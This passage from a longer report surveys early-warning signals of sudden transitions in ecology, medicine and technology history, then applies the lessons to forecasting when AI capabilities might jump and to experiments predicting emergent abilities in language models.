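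Part of the problem was that few of the lakes' sudden shifts were tipping points. O'Brien and colleagues looked at plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of these 18 groups met their criteria for a tipping point. In theory, the others had no slowing down to detect.

*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) found little evidence of slowing down before seizures, although several earlier studies had claimed to find it. The study analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures. It compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the record, then shuffled the seizure times to see what differences would arise by chance. About one recording site in seven showed a difference beyond chance, but most of those sites pointed to faster recovery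 before seizures. Only two or three patients showed slowing down that survived all the checks, at 1–2% of their sites. The statistics also varied strongly with the time of day, which could hide a weaker signal or imitate one.

### Noise, shocks and speed

A system can also tip while its recovery rate stays normal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens.

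The first is noise. The average time before random shocks push a system over the boundary grows in proportion to exp(Δ*V*/σ²), where Δ*V* measures the depth of the valley the system sits in. If Δ*V*/σ² is 8 and the variance of the shocks rises by a third, the exponent falls to 6 and the wait falls to about a seventh of its previous length. The system's measured variance also rises, but it recovers as fast as before, so variance alone can't distinguish larger shocks from slower recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest estimating the recovery rate directly, or checking whether outside conditions have become more variable.

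A single large shock, such as a megafire, can also push a system over the boundary without any warning sign in the earlier record.

The remaining mechanism is rate-induced tipping, in which outside conditions change faster than the system can follow. Suppose conditions move the resting point at speed *v*, and *y* is how far the system lags behind it. Let the pull back towards the resting point be *y*(1 − *y*), which weakens once the lag passes one half:

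$$\frac{dy}{dt} = v - y(1-y)$$

The pull never exceeds 0.25. When the conditions change at a speed of 0.2, the system settles at a lag of about 0.28. At 0.3, it falls further and further behind. The conditions pass through the same values in both cases, and if they stopped at any of these values, the system would have a stable resting point with a recovery rate of 1. A forecaster therefore needs the conditions' rate of change to distinguish the two cases, since a single measurement of the conditions can't do so and the system's own variance and autocorrelation may stay flat.

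The signals may move in the opposite direction from what is expected, even when a tipping point is approaching. In some models, the changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, so the system recovers faster and variance and autocorrelation fall.

### Warnings learned from examples

A neural network might learn a reliable combination of statistics even if no single statistic is reliable. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained networks to recognise flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. The training set had 2,000 simulated series with flickering and 2,000 without. They tested the networks on six unfamiliar simulated systems and made the comparison cases hard by adding a temporary burst of noise, which raised the variance although no transition was near.

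Each method's score was its AUC, the share of event and non-event pairs it ranked correctly (guessing gives 0.5). Variance scored about 0.5 on most of the six systems, and the networks scored much higher on all six.

The networks did worse on real data, flagging only three of five records that led up to a transition. Four of the records were body temperatures of dormice before hibernation, and one was a climate record from Ethiopia. No record without a transition was tested, so the false-alarm rate on real data is unknown. The networks also needed thousands of data points, so the researchers lengthened the real series by adding points along straight lines between measurements. As Boettiger and Hastings had warned, this kind of interpolation creates autocorrelation of its own.

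In the lake study, which included calm records, one version of an existing machine-learning model correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition but only 20% of those that didn't. At those rates, 44 transitions and 242 calm series would produce about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones.

Training on a system's own past may work better. In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on thousands of artificial variants of earlier transitions in the same kind of record, including oxygen loss in the Mediterranean, the ends of glacial periods and slumps in Pueblo construction. Of 12 later transitions, variance rose before nine, autocorrelation before seven and the classifier's warning before all 12. The classifier also beat both statistics on most of the records in comparisons that included calm periods. But this method needs a system that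 has already tipped at least once.

A system's average level sometimes warns of a transition better than its fluctuations do. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that fall into step as their coupling grows stronger. When they monitored only about four oscillators in a network of 100, a rise in the average synchrony among those few gave a much stronger warning than the variance of that synchrony.

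### Level against slope in the same patients

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. The yearly change in its level is called PSA velocity. Two American medical organisations used to recommend considering a biopsy for men whose PSA rose by more than 0.35 ng/ml a year, even if the level was low and a physical examination was normal.

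Vickers, Till and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of guidelines on prostate-specific antigen velocity in prostate cancer*, tested this advice on 5,519 men from the control arm of a prevention trial. A model with PSA level, age, family history and other standard factors had an AUC of 0.702. Adding velocity raised it to 0.709, which means the model correctly ranked less than one additional pair in a hundred, where each pair is a man with cancer and a man without. When a level rule and a velocity rule were set to spare about the same share of healthy men, the level rule found 23% of all cancers and the velocity rule found 19%. For high-grade cancers, the figures were 41% and 25%.

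According to the National Cancer Institute's *PSA Velocity Does Not Improve Prostate Cancer Detection*, the velocity rule would have found 115 extra cancers and led to 433 unnecessary biopsies. Lowering the PSA threshold from 4.0 to 2.5 ng/ml would have found 24 more cancers than the velocity rule, with nearly the same number of unnecessary biopsies.

The trial also avoided the bias that affects studies of past collapses. In ordinary practice, doctors are more likely to take a biopsy when a man's PSA is rising, so they find a larger share of the cancers in those men. In the trial, most men had a biopsy at the end whatever their PSA.

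Why did the slope add so little? If PSA grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then

$$\frac{d\,\text{PSA}}{dt} = g \cdot \text{PSA}$$

so velocity largely repeats the level. With growth of 10% a year, a man at 4 ng/ml gains 0.4 a year and exceeds the guideline's limit, while a man at 2 ng/ml gains 0.2 and doesn't, although both have the same growth rate. Noise makes matters worse. *Artificial neural network (ANN) velocity better identifies benign prostatic hyperplasia* (2008) puts the natural variability of PSA at up to 20%. At 2 ng/ml that is 0.4, more than the yearly change that was supposed to prompt a biopsy.

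A better measure of the rate of change may still help. *Prostate-Specific Antigen Trends Predict the Probability of Prostate Cancer* (2018), a study of US veterans, replaced velocity with an exponential growth rate above a constant cancer-free baseline. The growth rate had predictive value when a man's measurements lay close to the fitted trend, but little or none when they were widely scattered.

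Evidence from hospital wards is more favourable to rates of change. Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration on the wards*, used 269,999 admissions to five hospitals, of which 16,452 ended in cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. They built their models on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. Current vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78.

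Vital sign data support the earlier point about the noise in a slope. In *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019), nurses took readings about every four hours, and each slope used six readings, so it covered most of a day. Adding this slope to a vital sign's current value raised the AUC by 0.013 on average, while adding only the change since the last reading lowered it by 0.002.

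Including earlier readings helped most for blood pressure, with an improvement of 0.05, probably because people's normal pressures differ. A systolic pressure of 100 may be healthy in one patient and a steep fall in another, and only earlier readings can show which. Earlier readings help less with PSA, because a high level is itself a sign that something has been growing.

However, "trends" in this study included more than rates of change. The lowest value so far, which is a past level, improved the AUC by 0.012, almost as much as the slope did. Some of the gain therefore came from including earlier levels, and the study doesn't separate this from the effect of how fast they changed. Brekke and colleagues call the improvements minor and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. In continuously monitored COVID-19 patients, *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory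 Insufficiency* (2022) found that the mean was strongly associated with breathing failure and the slope was less informative, possibly because frequent readings pick up every change in a patient's activity.

### What carries over to AI

Critical slowing down applies poorly to the record of released AI systems. Detecting it requires a system that keeps returning to a resting point, measured over a stationary period, in which its statistics stay roughly constant. AI capability scores climb from one release to the next, and each release is a new system. Analysts could study the scatter around the trend line instead, but that scatter also depends on release dates and on changes to the tests. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that a new measuring instrument can by itself produce a false trend in variance or autocorrelation.

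The series are also too short. The usual guideline is at least 30 to 50 measurements per window, and a window often covers half the series, so a series often needs at least 60 to 100. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Pooling results across developers adds less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because the few leading developers share methods and hardware. A single training run is a better candidate, because researchers can measure it thousands of times and repeat it.

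The selection problem does apply to AI. Anyone who tests a warning sign only on abilities known for having jumped will overrate it, so the test should also include abilities that improved gradually.

The lesson from PSA also applies to AI time horizons. If a time horizon doubles every 196 days, its gain over the next year is always about 2.6 times its current value, so an alarm set on hours gained per year would add no information beyond the horizon itself. A change in the doubling time would be new information, but estimating a doubling time takes several measurements, as with trends in vital signs.

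## How often technology trends have jumped

Records of technical progress resemble AI capability scores more closely than measurements of lakes or patients do, because they mostly rise and each new record comes from a new machine. The research group AI Impacts collected such records to find out how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (38 in the closing summary), including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess ratings.

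### Sizing a jump in years

Suppose a record stood at 40 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so that the trend predicts 50 today. A new machine then scores 90. The gain of 50 units is worth 25 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have actually passed, so AI Impacts would call this a 20-year discontinuity. In general,

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{b} - \Delta t = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - \hat{y}}{b}$$

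where *b* is the earlier rate, Δ*t* the time since the last record and *ŷ* the value that the trend predicts. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms.

The rate *b* depends on judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers decided at each point whether past progress looked linear or exponential and where the relevant stretch began, then took the average rate over that stretch. They recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of a century or more "large". A discontinuity counts as "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point had plainly departed from it. A noisy or sparse series can produce a very high *D* that isn't robust.

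Because the formula divides by the old rate, a modest improvement in a stagnant field can count as thousands of years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, a record that had hardly changed since the pyramids. The tower was 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest structures standing at the time.

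### What the search found

Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
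| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

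Five more events, including the Burj Khalifa skyscraper, caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

Ocean liners had been getting faster in small, steady steps for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919. Their 16-hour flight was around four times as fast as the liners' record. Aeroplanes had improved gradually too. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could do about 30 miles an hour, a speed liners reached around 1909, but it couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles a crossing required. By the time planes had the range, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first crossing added all of that gain to the Atlantic record at once. Extrapolating the record would have missed the jump, but someone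 who followed the range and speed of planes could have predicted it.

Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers a distance *R* at an average speed of √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, that is about 7,000 knots. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' list of earlier jumps, a 1945 airliner, flew at 288 knots. The first missile to cross the ocean was therefore bound to break the record by a wide margin, and a forecaster could have estimated the date from the steady rise in rocket speeds.

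The record of explosives showed no such warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The 1945 bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Using these rounded figures, the jump equals 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, which is fairly close to AI Impacts' estimate, and 3 million years if it was linear. The relevant information was in physics. Scientists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and a chain reaction requires a critical mass of material. The United States also spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on developing the bomb.

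Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, show both a jump and a change in the rate of progress. The record for the highest such temperature began at 4.2 kelvins in 1911 and was rising by about 0.41 kelvins a year before the jump. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found an unusual ceramic that worked at about that temperature, a 26-year discontinuity but not a robust one. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvins the next year. Those 60 extra kelvins would have taken about 146 years at the old rate, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140. Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvins a year, about 14 times the old rate. The 1986 discovery gave about a year's warning of the larger jump, though mainly to people who realised that it had opened up a new class of materials.

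Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes, from what she calls a quick observation, that a jump makes further fast progress more likely. However, the method creates part of this link. Suppose a trend with a new record every year speeds up from 2 units a year to 40. The first record after the change represents 20 years of progress at the old rate, made in one year, so it counts as a 19-year discontinuity even though only the rate changed. AI Impacts usually adopted a faster trend only at its third point, so a change in rate alone could be counted as one or two jumps.

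### From the counts to a base rate

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 1% per decade. Someone who followed 20 unrelated trends for ten years would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend.

The true rate for technology in general is probably lower than AI Impacts' figures, which it describes as a loose upper bound. It gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty, and deliberately favoured promising cases. But some jumps may also be missing from the figures, which would make them too low, because researchers studied some trends only for limited periods.

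Sparse early data can make technology appear to have jumped when it didn't. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend.

Even for well-documented events, the apparent size of a jump depends on the choice of curve and metric. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the sizes of the largest British warships fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than conventional explosives. A commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements*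 objects that nobody would have thought to plot yield per dollar beforehand, and that it was the bomb's energy density that changed military strategy.

Another problem with applying the base rate to AI is how often new data arrive. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, which matches 0.1% a year if a trend gets a new point every fourteen years. An AI index with ten new points a year would have a 13% yearly chance of a jump using the per-point rate, but a 0.1% chance using the annual rate.

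The other problem is that a year of progress is a much larger improvement in a fast field. At a doubling time of 196 days, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000, turning one hour into 200 working years. A two-year jump could upset a safety plan, but AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it. The absence of a ten-year jump in either of its two AI trends is therefore only mildly reassuring. The 2008 jump in chess ratings was smaller than ten years, and the image-recognition network AlexNet came a few years early in 2012, though that estimate rests on only two years of earlier results.

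The count also leaves out quantities that start from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes them because every new product begins with a jump from zero. It argues that an important new ability should also show up as a jump in some broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit. That measure may jump too late for a safety team, which wants to know about a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

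### Christiano and Yudkowsky on trend lines

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects measures of AI progress to stay fairly smooth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks we can learn little from smooth lines about the events that matter most. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a long written conversation, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued a few days later. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on much of the near term, where both would extrapolate a straight line if they had one.

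Christiano's best argument is that if a powerful AI system would be worth a fortune, a slightly worse one would also be worth a lot, so somebody should build it first. When many well-funded teams compete, they use up the easy improvements, and each new system is slightly better than the last. Big jumps happen in neglected areas, for example when a large laboratory takes over a problem from lone programmers.

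He applies the same reasoning to AI that does AI research. If human researchers contribute 10 units of progress a year, and AI contributes 1 unit in the first year and doubles its contribution annually, total yearly progress is 11, 12, 14, 18, 26, then 42 units. The acceleration is large, but it takes several years, and anyone measuring the slope would notice it.

Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so after *n* generations one neutron has become *k*<sup>*n*</sup>. After 10,000 generations, almost nothing remains if *k* is 0.999, but there are about 22,000 neutrons if *k* is 1.001. An engineer who knows that 1 is the critical value can extrapolate *k* and predict when it will pass 1, but nobody knows the corresponding value for AI. *Can we use past progress to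 extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the companion site to the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that a forecaster can extrapolate perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but can't tell which abilities will appear at which value.

Yudkowsky also cites human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but have had almost none of the impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step and so should get useful intermediate systems. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but thinks the example still proves that a small change in design can make a vast range of abilities possible.

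The history of technology partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky names the Wright brothers' plane and the first nuclear reactor as prototypes that came from outside mainstream investment. Christiano replies that the plane had to improve greatly before it mattered. Planes took sixteen years to cross the Atlantic, which supports his point. He regards the atomic bomb as the limit of what is plausible. Grace found more jumps in secondary features of products than in measures of their main purpose, which fits Christiano's argument about investment, but she left open whether concentrated effort makes a trend smoother.

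They also disagreed about Go. Yudkowsky suspected that people had searched for a scale on which the success of DeepMind's Go programs looked predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before those programs appeared. By his figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead. By AI Impacts' standard, even his estimate makes AlphaZero a borderline discontinuity, though in a field with little earlier investment.

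Late in 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single event that both considered unlikely.

Broad measures of AI have mostly fit Christiano's view. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and although AI progress sped up in 2024, it did not jump ahead by many years. joelbkr reports in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people who now trust such lines were sceptical at first and changed their minds because the lines kept giving better predictions than their own guesses. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which also resembles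 the gradual acceleration Christiano described. None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who expects ordinary progress until a critical point. His position is hard to test in advance, since he said he would not be greatly surprised by either five years of stagnation in AI coding tools or a massive leap within two.

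## Experiments across model sizes

Researchers can train a series of language models that differ only in size. The small models are cheap to train, so if their results predict an ability that appears suddenly in the large ones, a developer can learn of it before starting the expensive training run.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of emergent abilities and argued that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not alone have predicted them. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. The scores of LaMDA models, another family, made the same rise at 68 billion, so the task alone doesn't determine the threshold.

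Performance that stays flat as models grow can be a misleading guide to what larger models will do. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. A later model, PaLM, did better than chance without a major change in architecture, using about eight times as much training compute.

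Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many such jumps to the scoring rule. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An answer that gets credit only if all *L* of its tokens are right is like the 100-step job described earlier. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, errors are independent and the loss per token, −ln *p*, falls as a power of the model's size *N*, then

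$$\text{success}(N) = p(N)^L = \exp\big(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\big)$$

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. With 50 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.90 gives 0.5% success and 0.99 gives 60%. The table shows a made-up series in which the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Accuracy per token | Success on a 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.003% |
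| 10 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 52% |

On a 100-question test, the two smallest models would probably both score zero, even though the second is far better than the first and scores are about to rise.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the jumps depend on how performance is measured, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they still counted wrong answers but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict scoring rule.

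Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share is striking only if much less than 92% of the tasks use those rules.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers improves in small models while their accuracy stays flat. They didn't find a way to predict from the loss where the accuracy would take off. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* goes further: this 2024 paper reports a tipping point in the smoother measures too. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the probability of the right answer began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. (Pretraining loss measures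 how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text.)

A smooth measure may also be the wrong one to care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user benefits only when the whole program is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related point that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, in which case it would explain that jump without helping anyone predict the next one.

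To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with model size, a problem that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 8%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The right option is three times as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

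The researchers measured how much different scoring methods weakened the relationship between scores and training compute, using five model families and twelve tests. On one science test, the log-likelihood of the right answer (the logarithm of its probability) had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they calculated the right answer's probability relative to only the listed options, this fell to about 40% of the questions. Converting to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had smoothed some jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore it.

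These forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The rest included sudden improvements, scores that got worse with size, scores that changed direction, and scores too noisy to extrapolate. The pattern could also differ between experiments on the same task. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. Developers therefore can't assume that a curve from someone else's models will hold for their own.

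Pretraining loss is a better guide when the models have similar training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that one group found loss corresponds to capability even when size and architecture change, provided the training data stay the same. Published models from different developers are rarely trained on the same data.

### Measuring rare successes

If small models succeed once in ten thousand attempts, a researcher can make ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had each model keep answering a question until it had produced one or two correct answers, or had used up about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is

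$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

where *r* is the number of successes and *K* the number of attempts. A single success on the 20,000th attempt gives 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. If the formula for multi-token answers holds, log(−log PU) is a straight line when plotted against log *N*, and a forecaster can extend the line to a larger model.

Two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters were trained, and all but the largest were used to predict the largest model's performance. Because questions differ in difficulty, the best method fitted a separate curve to each one and also used the loss on the correct answers.

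| Task and model series | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, series 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, series 2 | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Understanding dates, series 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emoji, series 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Predictions made by fitting a single curve to each whole test were off by 9% to 21%. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) instead groups questions on which small models improve in similar ways before it extrapolates.

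The predictions in the table are impressive, but they extrapolate only a short way. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. Hu and colleagues predicted the early part of the curve, where success rates are low. This is useful for a warning, but they didn't predict the steep part.

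On five of eight tests in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, improvement sped up with size even on this scale, instead of following the straight line. The other three tests were too hard for the smallest models to give usable estimates. Long chains of reasoning wouldn't explain the speed-up, because if each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain and progress slows. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one of them overtakes the others as models grow.

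Suppose a slowly improving mechanism succeeds with probability exp(−10*N*<sup>−0.1</sup>) and a faster one with probability exp(−40*N*<sup>−0.5</sup>), where *N* is model size, and the model does as well as the better of the two. At sizes 1 and 10 the slow mechanism is ahead, with success rates of 0.005% and 0.04%. Extending its curve to size 1,000 gives 0.7%, but the fast mechanism is ahead by then and the actual rate is 28%. The precise measurements of the small models were correct, but they described only the slow mechanism. Hu and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the tasks where improvement sped up, though only after the fact and with 20 questions per task. They say they can't yet predict such cases.

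A later method can be used even when models solve none of the problems. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert's written solution and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it. The method combines measures such as the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, and gives more weight to rare tokens or to positions where the model is uncertain.

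Patel and colleagues tested these measures on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The measures ranked the models on unfamiliar tests with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary text. In a separate experiment, they used early checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) to predict accuracy across an 18-fold range of compute, a wider range than Hu and colleagues showed, with about half the error of the alternatives. However, the method needs expert solutions, so it can only test for abilities that forecasters have already thought of.

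### Moving the jump by finetuning

Finetuning trains an already trained model further on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning makes an ability emerge in weaker models, and that using more examples makes the ability emerge in even weaker ones. A developer can therefore produce the jump early in its existing models, measure how the point of emergence shifts with the number of examples, and extrapolate to where it would be without finetuning.

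They described the score with a line that is flat and then bends:

$$\text{score} = A\cdot\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *D* the number of finetuning examples and *E* the loss at which the ability appears. *B* is the score from guessing, *A* sets how steeply the score rises after the bend, and the fit also estimates *k*, α and *C*. The forecast sets *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

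The experiment used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without finetuning, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on four tests, while the two larger models eventually rose above it. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the jump remained when Snell and colleagues scored the probability of the right answer, so strict scoring alone did not explain the jumps on those tests. They fitted the equations only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked the forecasts against the larger models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the point where the jump occurred.

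To find out how early the method would have worked, they removed the later checkpoints. They compared the compute behind the last checkpoint they needed with the compute behind the first model to show the ability:

| Test | Compute ahead | Lead time if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
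| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

The last column is only an illustration because it uses an assumed growth rate. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones missed the target, probably because of noise.

The margin of 0.1 nats is also generous. In a separate forecast for the LLaMA 2 models, 0.15 nats corresponded to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to almost a tripling in size. For the smaller OpenLLaMA models, whose loss falls faster as they grow, it would correspond to a smaller increase. Many of the errors were also well below 0.1 nats.

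The LLaMA 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

Snell and colleagues' forecasts extend to models trained with up to about four times the compute, far less than the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. But OpenAI forecast performance on tasks where small models already had some success, and it didn't disclose its method. Predicting the change from no measurable success to some is harder. Finetuning helps with this if a developer can collect examples of the ability it fears. It may help less with long projects that combine many skills, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge.

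### Runs that differ only by chance

All these forecasts assume that a model's size or loss determines what it can do. But training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

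The typical run therefore jumped from failure to success at some size, while the average over all runs changed much more smoothly. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared, well before most runs succeeded. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule hadn't created the groups.

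Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the experiments started from existing Qwen2.5 models, whose last layers were randomly reset before further training with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the new training data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly 25% or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model answered in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest skill. Resetting layers also isn't the same as training from scratch.

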